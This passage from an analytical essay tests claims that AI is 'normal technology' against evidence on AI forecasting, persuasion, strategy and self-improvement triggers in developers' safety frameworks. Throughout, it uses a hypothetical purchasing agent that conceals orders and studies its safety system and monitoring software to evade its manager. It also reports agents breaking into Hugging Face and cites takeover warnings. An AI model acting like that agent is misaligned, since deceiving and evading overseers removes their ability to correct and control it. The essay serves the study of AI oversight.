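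In *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, published on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander, a blogger who has also worked with the AI Futures Project, tries to estimate how much forecasting can still improve. The evidence for a low ceiling comes from a 2010 study co-written by Daniel Reeves, which found that prediction markets, where people bet on outcomes, beat simple statistical models by only about 3% on sports and 6% on box-office takings. Alexander replies that sport is unusually hard to predict, because leagues use salary caps and drafts to keep teams even. On Metaculus, a forecasting site with mostly geopolitical questions, professionals' Brier scores were 0.13 points better than those of a forecaster who always says 50%, compared with an equivalent gap of 0.04 in the sports data.

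Alexander then supposes that the best possible AI would improve on top forecasters by about as much as earlier advances improved on what came before. One comparison is with chess. When computers first beat the world champion, a one-pawn handicap was enough to put people ahead again, but they now need about 2.4 pawns, so top players had evidently been some way short of perfect play. If a good prediction market gives a 50% chance to an event that does happen, these comparisons imply that the best possible AI would give it 54% to 62% on average. Alexander admits that some of the inputs are rough calculations, but thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will go far beyond the best people.

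According to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, by summer 2026 the best AI and human forecasters were too close to tell which were better. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the AI systems may be copying market prices. Even if AI and human forecasters were equally good, that would not refute Narayanan and Kapoor, who predicted only that AI would not meaningfully outperform humans. Alexander, who generally disagrees with them, has found no decisive refutation of this prediction.

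A low ceiling would not necessarily protect overseers, because small advantages add up. An agent that wins 54% of independent contests has about a 75% chance of winning most of 100 of them, and more than a 99% chance of winning most of 1,000. A trader with a slight edge can get rich this way. A small edge is less useful to an agent that is hiding something, because its manager may close its account the first time she catches it.

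The argument about speed also looks weaker for an agent than for a reactor, because an agent, unlike a reactor, can study its safety system to find out what the system ignores. And speed gives an agent something like extra attention. It can compare 500 ways of splitting an order overnight, while the manager has only Friday afternoon for checking. She can give the checking to fast software, but then the software has to be as capable as the agent.

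### Whether anyone knows how to build it

Other writers base their doubts on the technology. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (*Science*, 2025), Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues argue that large models summarise and reorganise information that people have produced, as print, markets and bureaucracies do, and that it is a mistake to see them as intelligent agents. Intelligent agents perceive and act on a changing world, build and revise their own models of it, and come up with new goals. Farrell and colleagues think that making large models bigger will not make them intelligent agents.

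Shalizi (2025), one of the co-authors, describes language models as "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval." In *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see today's models as the beginnings of agents with their own motives. However, Farrell and colleagues see no reason in principle why an artificial system could not one day have the abilities they list, since human brains do. They consider such systems very far off and want to discuss them separately.

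But an agent can out-plan people without being self-motivated. The furniture maker gives it a goal, and software around the model lets it send the orders. Even if the model only retrieves and recombines what people have written, people have written a great deal about fraud and how auditors catch it. The comparison to markets and bureaucracies isn't reassuring either, since a lone trader rarely outguesses a market. Still, they are a closer precedent than boilers. Farrell and colleagues point out that societies tempered them with institutions such as deposit insurance and securities regulation, which took sustained effort to build.

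The computer scientist Cal Newport is blunter. He writes in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that we have no idea how to create superintelligent machines and don't even know if they are possible. If they are, he thinks they are many key innovations away and that simply scaling up language models won't be nearly enough.

Engineers have often made language models work without understanding why. Farrell and Shalizi, who do not believe in superintelligence, compare the process to alchemy in *AI as Social Technology*. If engineers got this far without a good theory of what they were building, lacking one for the next step is not much of a barrier. Not knowing how to build an AI that could out-plan people who use AI is therefore a weaker reason than usual not to expect one soon.

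According to Newport, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face because OpenAI took a common kind of agent, added dangerous features, removed restrictions and released many of them into a poorly secured environment. Newport expects more "cyber mayhem" of this kind rather than a catastrophe, and thinks the companies can avoid it by following common-sense safety protocols. This supports governing agents by ordinary precedent. But if agents can get past their limits without being superintelligent, denying that they are superintelligent doesn't show that the limits will hold.

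In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) expects much faster progress. Lambert predicts that within a few years models will be superhuman at engineering the large systems of chips that train and run AI, and thinks it reasonable to expect the automation of research into model architecture and training data in two to three years. Much of this work is easy to check, because engineers can measure whether a training run got faster. But Lambert does not think this will make the models dramatically different in nature, and allows that they may never have economically valuable superhuman traits outside maths and coding.

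Strategy is only partly checkable in this way. A developer can score a simulated negotiation instantly and have an agent play millions of them. With real managers and auditors, feedback is slow and mistakes can do real damage. Narayanan and Kapoor draw a similar contrast between AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself for a few hours, and self-driving cars, which took more than two decades because of the need for safety. So agents may well get good at coding before they get good at handling real overseers. But an agent that was superhuman only at coding might still find a flaw in the software that enforces its permissions.

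The dismissal also has a political version. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) argues that talk of superintelligence has very little to do with scientific consensus, and that it casts AI companies as humanity's reluctant guardians and draws attention away from present harms such as the surveillance of warehouse workers. Perhaps it does, but a prediction can be correct even if companies profit from it.

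### What depends on the answer

If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about people who use AI, the agent will be roughly the kind of opponent that the controls were designed to handle. It will sometimes fool the manager, as a dishonest buyer might, but good software and a suspicious auditor will catch it often enough for penalties to work. A year of clean trials will be real evidence that the agent is trustworthy, and the long experience of regulating companies will be a fair guide to governing agents.

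If Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong, and an agent can out-plan people who use AI, then clean trials and past success with companies are no longer good evidence about agents. There is also less reason to rely on the market, which they expect to be the main force keeping people in control because "Poorly controlled AI will be too error prone to make business sense." An agent that out-plans its overseers need not look error-prone. If its timber arrives on time and under budget, the furniture maker has a strong commercial reason to give it more to do.

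Other parts of their case would still hold. The bank would still refuse payments above $50,000. Hospitals and courts might still be slow to adopt AI, since adoption depends on how institutions behave. Their warning about drastic policies would hold only in part. They argue that interventions designed for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal technology. That is a good reason for caution while the question is open, but it would not be a reason to reject such policies once agents were out-planning the people in charge of them.

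## Tests of the predicted limits on AI forecasting, persuasion and strategy

Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at geopolitical forecasting, or at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. Since the Knight First Amendment Institute published these predictions, researchers have compared AI systems with superforecasters, champion debaters and professional fundraisers. An agent trying to get past the purchasing manager could use forecasting to guess what she will check and persuasion to talk her out of checking it.

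### Forecasting

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a benchmark that compares AI systems with superforecasters. Its questions are only about events that haven't happened yet, so no system can have read the answers. Some questions come from prediction markets, according to the research group Epoch AI, and software generates the rest from databases of data such as share prices.

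The benchmark uses the Brier score, in which lower is better, and adjusts it for the difficulty of the questions. A forecaster who always gave the right answer a 72% chance would score 0.28², or about 0.08. One who always gave it 68% would score about 0.10, and one who always said 50% would score 0.25. In October 2025 superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* The models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the Institute projected that they would catch up in late 2026.

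AI systems seem to have caught up slightly sooner. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported in July 2026 that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from the company Cassi AI, searches for recent information, has several models make forecasts, and gives their reasoning to another model that produces the final forecast. It was the first system to rank above the superforecasters' median on the market questions, which leave less to look up because they often concern one-off events.

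However, the superforecasters in this comparison last made predictions in 2024. The Institute uses a statistical extrapolation to cover the period since then, which it acknowledges gets less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the result, objects that the AI systems keep improving while the human baseline stays fixed.

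The market questions have a different problem because the systems can see the market price. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous critique, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had improved on the price they were given. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 had done worse than the price, and none had beaten it once Dominus allowed for the number of tests. The two that came closest were Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median, so the objection applies to humans as well as AI systems. A market price pools the judgement of many people, so copying it is not evidence that a system can out-predict them.

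Metaculus's design is fairer for this purpose, because ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as the bots in the same season, and the bots can't see their answers. Between January and April 2026, Metaculus compared the professionals' combined forecast with that of the ten best of 173 bots on 99 questions. A typical question was how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter. The professionals led by an average of 1.25 points per question, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.37 points behind to 4.87 points ahead. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points.

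The points are on a logarithmic scale. If the professionals gave the correct answer to a yes-or-no question a 70% chance, a 20-point lead would mean the bots gave it about 57%, and a 1.25-point lead would mean they gave it about 69%.

The newest result is from 1 December 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won again, but by 0.26 points, which is far too little to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals beat every individual bot, down from nine in the spring.

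In summer 2026, an AI system also won the site's seasonal open tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time, according to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* (2026). In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) considers such cups closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head tests. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters.

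De Neufville thinks the main advantage of these systems is how much they can read. One of them worked through Amharic election results in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board and followed the Pope's travel through Vatican newsletters. In half an hour, a language model can do research that would take de Neufville a week. This is some evidence that part of the error people can't remove comes from lack of time rather than chance.

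AI has caught up with the professionals without clearly passing them. We would see this if people were already close to the limit, but also if AI were on its way past them. The bots made up about 19 points in a year, which fits the second explanation, but they gained only about one more point between spring and summer 2026. That slowdown might be the start of a plateau or noise.

Superforecasters have also made at least one bad mistake about AI. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, recalls that in 2022 a group of them gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did. This is a reason not to rely too heavily on expert expectations of a plateau, though one miss doesn't show that superforecasters are bad at forecasting.

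### Persuasion

Most trials of AI persuasion measure changes of opinion. In one published in *Science* in December 2025, nearly 77,000 people talked to 19 language models about 707 political issues. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, report that each tenfold increase in a model's computing power added about 1.6 percentage points to its persuasive effect. LSE's *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025) reports that arguments packed with information worked best, but that the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

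Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested whether skilled people could persuade as well as AI. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes with either an AI system or a person, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The researchers gave the best human persuaders time to prepare and prizes of up to £1,000. The 56 debaters, including four world champions, chose the issues.

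| Human persuaders | Preparation | Change in opinion (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 3 hours of live practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of live practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | A further 8 hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

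The coaching tool let the debaters practise against the AI that had beaten them, and see how the researchers had instructed it and what it would have written at any point in their past conversations. They made more factual claims afterwards, but the improvement in their persuasiveness was too small to be statistically significant. No individual persuader in these groups had an estimated effect above the AI average. The AI's lead was only slightly smaller among participants who knew more about the issue, at 5.4 points compared with 7.0 among those who knew less.

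A further experiment suggests that the AI's lead came from the length and speed of its replies. The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters.

This result doesn't fully fit either side's view. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect roughly what happened at equal speed and length, where the best-prepared people matched the AI. But they also hold that speed is irrelevant in most areas, and it seems to have mattered a great deal in this one. The result suggests that the furniture maker could use permissions to limit the length and number of messages its agent sends to anyone who can widen the agent's access, although the company would also lose some useful information.

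People can change an opinion without giving anything up, so these results bear only indirectly on the prediction about self-interest. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured behaviour instead. They recruited 14,779 British adults and had AI systems urge some of them to sign a real petition with their real names and email addresses. In the first study, the people urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than people who had a neutral chat, and they gave the organisation behind the petition an average of 8p more from a bonus payment. In the second study, they were 19.7 points more likely to sign.

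The versions of the AI that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Supplying information, the best strategy for changing minds, was the worst of eight for getting people to sign. The AI mostly got people who already supported the cause to act, which is easier than getting someone to do what they would otherwise refuse. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the actions as relatively low-cost, and the study didn't compare the AI with human persuaders.

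In the last experiment of the trial with the debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues had AI systems and 18 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm ask people to give real money to Save the Children. The canvassers earned £140 an hour and were eligible for the same top prizes as the debaters. The AI was more than three times as effective as the canvassers.

In a later experiment, reported in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants made a donation decision after talking to a chatbot, after talking to another person, or without advice. Their donations did not differ across the three conditions, although they rated the chatbot as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, and also as more sycophantic. People who find a chatbot convincing therefore don't necessarily act differently, at least when it isn't being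 used to get a particular result. The chatbot here was an adviser, while the one in the Save the Children experiment was a fundraiser.

Some writers also doubt that these effects carry over to ordinary life. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that campaigns and intelligence agencies all have access to this technology, so its effects should be visible by now, but finds no evidence of them. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, thinks persuasive ability may be hard to turn into real influence. Participants in the petition trials were paid for their attention, whereas most voters can ignore a chatbot.

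This is a good reason to expect a smaller effect on elections than the trials suggest. It is less reassuring about overseers, because reading the agent's messages is part of the purchasing manager's job. Simon also distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect, from manipulation, which deceives them, but an agent with something to hide could use either.

### Games, negotiation and business

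Unlike forecasting questions, games have opponents who change their plans in response to the player. AI has beaten expert players even in games where much of the information is hidden. In 2019 Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker over 10,000 hands. AI took longer to beat the best players at Stratego, in which players can't see what their opponent's pieces are. *Superhuman AI for Stratego* (Sokota et al., 2025) describes a program that plays far better than they do and was trained for a few thousand dollars.

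Both games reward bluffing and planning against a live opponent, which makes them better evidence about strategy than any forecasting score. But they have fixed rules and clear winners, and the programs learned by playing huge numbers of games against themselves, while an agent can't practice this way against a company's auditors.

The game Diplomacy is closer to office politics. Seven players negotiate in private, make promises they are free to break, then move at the same time. In 2022 Meta's program Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league. It scored more than twice the average of its human opponents and finished in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero played well, but not better than the best human players. Its opponents also didn't know they were dealing with a program, whereas the manager knows her agent is one.

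Negotiation experiments often set agents against other agents. In *Advancing AI Negotiations* (2025), Vaccaro and colleagues held a competition in which people wrote instructions for AI agents, then ran well over 100,000 negotiations between the agents. Warm agents did well overall, and dominant ones were good at claiming a larger share. The agents faced opponents that responded to them, but a contest among agents can't show whether the winner would out-negotiate a skilled person.

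War games can be even harder to interpret. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth et al., 2024) compared the choices of 214 national security experts with those of language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and changes in the scenario affected the models significantly. The experiment did not test whether the people or the models would have won, so it is evidence about the danger of delegating such decisions rather than about strategic skill.

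Simulated businesses mostly test whether an agent can stick to a plan. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had language models run an imaginary vending machine for months of simulated time, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. The best model ended with an average of about $2,200, compared with about $840 for the one person who tried it. But even good models had runs in which they misread a delivery date and never recovered.

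In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office for about a month and lost money, partly because the staff talked it into discounts. The staff out-planned the agent using only chat messages. But both business experiments used models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, so they are weak evidence about the agents of late 2026.

### People working with AI

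None of the contests so far has compared people who use AI with AI working alone, which is the comparison that matters most to the dismissing answer. If people who use AI keep pace with it as it improves, the furniture maker can respond to a better agent by giving its manager a better assistant. Otherwise, better assistants will still help her, but the agent will improve by more than she does.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, analyzed 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023 that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better on its own, by a small but statistically significant 0.23 standard deviations.

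Although the average doesn't show it, adding the AI tended to help when people were better at the task, while adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better, because people overruled good advice or accepted bad advice. Someone who is better at the task is probably also better at judging which advice to take. Combinations therefore worked least well when the AI was ahead, which is the situation that worries overseers. Most of the systems tested were much simpler than current language models, and few of the tasks involved strategy, so the analysis is better evidence about those earlier systems than about strategic planning by current ones.

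A medical trial found that doctors using a model scored well below the model working alone. Goh and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 doctors difficult cases and let half of them use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for those with the model and 74% for those without it. GPT-4 alone, with carefully written instructions, scored 92%. Training would presumably have helped, since much of the gap may have come from how the doctors used the model.

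*The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) tested something closer to business strategy. It had language models and people predict which of 30 live projects on Kickstarter, a crowdfunding site, would raise the most money. They made their forecasts before the outcomes existed. Each model compared every project with every other in both orders, for a total of 870 comparisons. The human evaluators' rankings had correlations of 0.04 to 0.45 with the real ranking, where 1 is a perfect match. Neither pooled forecasts nor teams of people and AI beat the best model on its own.

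Thirty crowdfunding projects are a small sample, and picking winners is different from beating a rival. Still, the result goes against the idea that a person's judgement will reliably add something to a strong model's. The coaching tool in the persuasion trial also didn't bring the debaters up to the AI's level. But those debaters had trained with AI and then wrote their own replies during the conversations. A debater who could send the AI's drafts would presumably have done about as well as the AI.

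Forecasting is the most encouraging case for people. De Neufville says top human forecasters already use AI to find information and supplement their own analysis. To the extent that the Metaculus professionals do the same, the tournaments compare people using AI with AI alone, and the people are doing about as well. But de Neufville also treats it as an open question how much human supervision forecasting agents still need.

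Using more AI systems doesn't necessarily help either. In the summer tournament, the ten best bots together came within 0.26 points of the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots lost to them by 12 points, according to Wilson. An overseer who pools the opinions of many assistants can do worse than one who picks a few good ones, but to pick them she needs a record of which have been right. Metaculus can compile that record once it is known how the forecast events turned out. The manager would have to find out which assistants had missed a concealed purchase, and she may never learn that there was one.

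A doctor who copied GPT-4's diagnosis would have performed as well as GPT-4, and deferring to the AI may be sensible in medicine or crowdfunding. But an overseer who deferred to her assistant in the same way would depend on it for most of her protection.

### How the predictions stand

The forecasting prediction has held so far, but narrowly. As of December 2026, no bot team has beaten the Metaculus professionals over a season, and ForecastBench results are more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead. What counts as "meaningfully outperform" is debatable, but a win by bots of several points a question in two consecutive seasons would be hard to reconcile with the prediction. The questions ranged well beyond geopolitics, so a stricter test would look at elections and conflicts separately.

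Strictly speaking, the persuasion prediction remains untested. Donors to Save the Children gave up their own money, but Narayanan and Kapoor had discounted charitable gifts as evidence before the trial. A proper test would ask people to do something they would regret on reflection, such as giving up a password or taking a bad loan, and compare AI with skilled human con artists. Researchers can't easily run such a test ethically, though they could simulate parts of it.

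The prediction rests on the expectation that people are already close to the limit in persuasion, which the evidence supports less well. AI has since beaten champion debaters at changing opinions and professional canvassers at raising money. This advantage might well shrink when an act requires the person to give something up, but it would be odd if it disappeared completely.

Their broader claim, that AI is in no useful sense ahead of people who use it, may be true of forecasting but looks doubtful as a general rule. People with AI did much worse than the best AI alone in the diagnosis experiment, and no better in the Kickstarter experiment. Neither experiment involved an opponent, so they don't show whether a manager with good tools would lose to an agent trying to deceive her.

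Laboratory tasks are better evidence that a skill exists than of how effective it will be in the real world. Real institutions have delays, and people in them can refuse to answer, ask a colleague or change the rules, which a poker player cannot do, so laboratory results look too favourable to AI. But an agent at work can wait for a good moment and try several approaches, while a persuasion trial allows one short conversation with a stranger. To measure strategic superiority more directly, researchers would have to give an agent a hidden goal, give its overseers their best tools, and count how often they catch it.

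## The argument that the question can wait

Tests of forecasting and persuasion may not settle for years whether agents can out-plan people who use AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also suggest that nobody needs to settle it yet, because superior AI planners, if they ever come, will come later, when people will be better placed to deal with them. Firms put off most questions about software in the same way. The furniture maker has no policy for an agent that out-plans its purchasing manager, and few people would blame the firm for that while its agent is still splitting timber orders on the same afternoon.

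People can argue that the question can wait without denying that agents could out-plan us. But the argument for ordinary precedent then holds only for a limited time, and it works only if someone will notice when that time ends and can still act.

### How the wording has changed

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor describe a world with far more advanced AI than today's. They write "We do not know" about what comes after it. They compare their position to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when it would have been useful to prepare for an industrial world but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They see no need to look further ahead because they reject "fast takeoff", in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within a year or less. If their scenario comes about, people can prepare for the next stage then.

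Much depends on that rejection. People can wait until they reach each stage to prepare for it if change is slow, but not if one stage might follow another within months.

The technology publisher O'Reilly quotes Narayanan's view in 2025 that the arrival of recursive self-improvement would not be "an exception to these patterns", meaning the slow spread of new tools through workplaces.

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI automates its own research and soon becomes superintelligent. Both groups accept that AI will be a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within a decade, the normal technology view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this will happen,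 because they think strong AGI can't be built in a lab and would need a long feedback loop with the real world, which would limit the pace. If it came gradually, their framework might stay helpful during the transition, though they consider the endpoint too distant to plan for.

The "and/or" hides an important difference. If the view had failed, people who followed it would have been wrong to leave strong AGI out of their plans, but if it had only stopped being useful, following it until then might have been sensible.

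In the July 2026 keynote in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan called the framework correct and useful "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave recursive self-improvement (RSI) as an example. In a note that September, he wrote that people don't have to be involved in every task as long as they can oversee the whole process at enough points. But he said this balance "can break" under "full RSI". He therefore recommended the closed loop, in which AI builds its successor without people, as a better target for regulation than computing power or superintelligence.

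So the main exception by late 2026 was an event that had not counted as one in 2025. The change is smaller than it looks, because Narayanan and Kapoor had already conceded in 2025 that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if companies achieved recursive self-improvement, and Narayanan still doubts that it would lead to superintelligence. The change is also an improvement, because a view is easier to test when its holders say what would make them give it up.

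### What waiting requires

Suppose the furniture maker decides to leave the agent's permissions alone for now and tighten them once the agent starts to out-plan the manager. The company needs a trigger for ending the wait and a way to observe it. It then needs enough time to respond, which might include rehiring the buyers it let go. Someone at the company must also have the authority to act and a reason to do so.

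"Starts to out-plan the manager" is a bad trigger because she probably wouldn't notice it. Her Friday reports would look better than before, with fewer odd invoices and a sound reason for every order. A better trigger would happen earlier and be easier to see, such as the agent passing a test of its ability to conceal, or its developer announcing a much more capable model. An early trigger will cause some false alarms, which the company has to be willing to accept.

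### Self-improvement as a trigger

The closed loop has a big advantage as a trigger because a developer ought to know whether people are still choosing its experiments, whereas nobody has a good way to check whether a model could deceive its auditors.

It is less clear what counts as closing the loop. In the keynote, Narayanan points out that a company could claim recursive self-improvement if a model suggested changes to its own design and the company tested them automatically and kept those that worked. Narayanan calls this glorified hyperparameter search (an automated search for better settings). At the other extreme, AI would replace the creativity of the entire worldwide research community. A regulator would have to draw a line somewhere between the two.

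Narayanan's September note responded to a chart of how much of its research work Anthropic had automated, on which level 5, the highest, stood at 0%. Narayanan expects no sudden change even if AI does every task that anyone can specify, because people will still do the hard-to-specify work between tasks, and this bottleneck will keep them in control.

But the bottleneck could stop working before anyone removes it. A research manager may go on approving experiments after she has lost the ability to judge them, much as the purchasing manager might sign a well-argued request in the last hour of the quarter. The loop would still formally be open, but control depends more on whether she understands the research than on whether she signs off on it. OpenAI, in a passage that Narayanan quotes with approval, warns that people could end up "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no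 longer understand".

This trigger also doesn't match the problem. In the keynote, Narayanan separates recursive self-improvement, humanlike AI, economically transformative AI and superintelligence, and argues that none of them implies any of the others. If that is right, agents could also become better strategists than their overseers without recursive self-improvement, since human engineers might train them on millions of simulated negotiations. Conversely, recursive self-improvement that only made models cheaper to run would not affect the Friday review. Recursive self-improvement is a good reason to stop waiting, but people who wait for it alone could miss the change that makes their controls fail.

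### Triggers in developers' own rules

AI developers have the same problem, and some have written triggers into their safety rules. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, sets out the reasoning behind many of these rules. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. One such argument, the argument from inability, is that the system could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Once the system could cause one, the developer has to argue that control measures would stop it, that it can be trusted not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it safe.

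Deferring the question amounts to an argument from inability, namely that overseers can wait because current agents aren't good enough at strategy to beat them. This argument gets weaker with every better model, and the arguments that would replace it take years of research to develop.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 defined in advance two levels of "instrumental reasoning", which includes a model's ability to work out its own situation and get around oversight. At the lower level, without further safeguards, the company could no longer rule out that a model would seriously undermine human control, so it proposed automated monitoring of the model's written reasoning. At the higher level, this monitoring, the company's version of the Friday review, would no longer be enough to rule that out, and the framework left the next safeguard to future research.

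OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set its highest threshold for self-improvement at fully automated AI research. One sign would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months. OpenAI said it would halt further development at that level until it had specified good enough safeguards.

Anthropic's current threshold, in force since July 2026, is lower. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Anthropic will have reached "dramatically accelerated progress" when it sees or expects overall progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The doubling must plausibly be due to AI automating the work rather than to more computing power or other inputs. So a threefold acceleration due to AI would pass Anthropic's threshold but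 fall well short of OpenAI's 2025 indicator.

### Whether anyone can see the trigger

Anthropic's threshold has already been tested. In a February 2026 report, the company argued that the risk from automated research was low. METR (2026), a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, reviewed the argument and concluded in May that the report did not adequately support it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR criticised for its sample size and framing. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that AI would speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

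Anthropic's public risk report in August put the speed-up from AI at less than double. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a central estimate of just under two but said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

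METR published a fuller study in November. Its staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees, and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports a speed-up of 1.9 times on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

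The interval runs from well below two to well above it, so these data can't show whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. The answer also depends on how one reads the rule. If AI caused 80% of a 90% increase in speed, AI alone made progress about 1.7 times as fast. One could say that the company has more or less reached its threshold by counting the total increase, or that it hasn't by counting only AI's share. Cotra, who works at METR but was not part of the study, thinks Anthropic has crossed it. Anthropic told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

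The public can see much less than METR could. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers go faster. This reason is respectable, and it will apply to any evidence of rapid self-improvement, because evidence that a company has found a faster method may also help a rival copy it.

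OpenAI has proposed a simpler gauge, pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before developers train it further to be useful. A lower loss is better. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record and argued for making pretraining loss a shared measure for safety standards. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan: each company would commit not to cross an agreed limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour reached a given milestone. This trigger is well designed in principle, because it ties more capability to better oversight.

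However, the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn by trial and error to solve problems and act as assistants. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, whose losses were about the same although their capability scores were 127 and 149. Kaplan's company has also warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage developers to get more out of reinforcement learning. An agent probably learns much of its skill at getting past opponents in that later stage, so a limit on loss could miss the skill that worries overseers.

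### How near the trigger is

The forecasters with the shortest timelines have shortened them further. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combined METR's two estimates into the 1.7-fold speed-up and found that it was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. They now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. By this they mean, roughly, AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than the world's best researchers and no AI. Before METR's study, even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave this only a 50% chance before 2029. In the joint essay a year earlier, all the authors had expected strong AGI in 2029 at the earliest.

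According to *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has also changed his mind, now thinks AI systems could take over within six to twelve months, and has called for a pause.

A second piece of evidence comes from OpenAI's loss figures. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to the results of 13 models. The logarithmic measure of error fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. But *gw's Shortform* (2026), written under a pseudonym, offers an ordinary explanation, which is that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. If so, the sharp drop is mostly catching up, and it should slow down again. The figures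 for the next few models should help to show whether this explanation is right.

The novelist and futurist Ramez Naam made the best-developed case against an explosion a few weeks before METR's study. Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, accepts that AI already helps to improve AI, but estimates that the feedback would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. A simplified version of the loop shows why this matters. Suppose each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to produce a further improvement r times as large. If r is less than 1, the gains shrink each round and add up to

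1/(1 − r)

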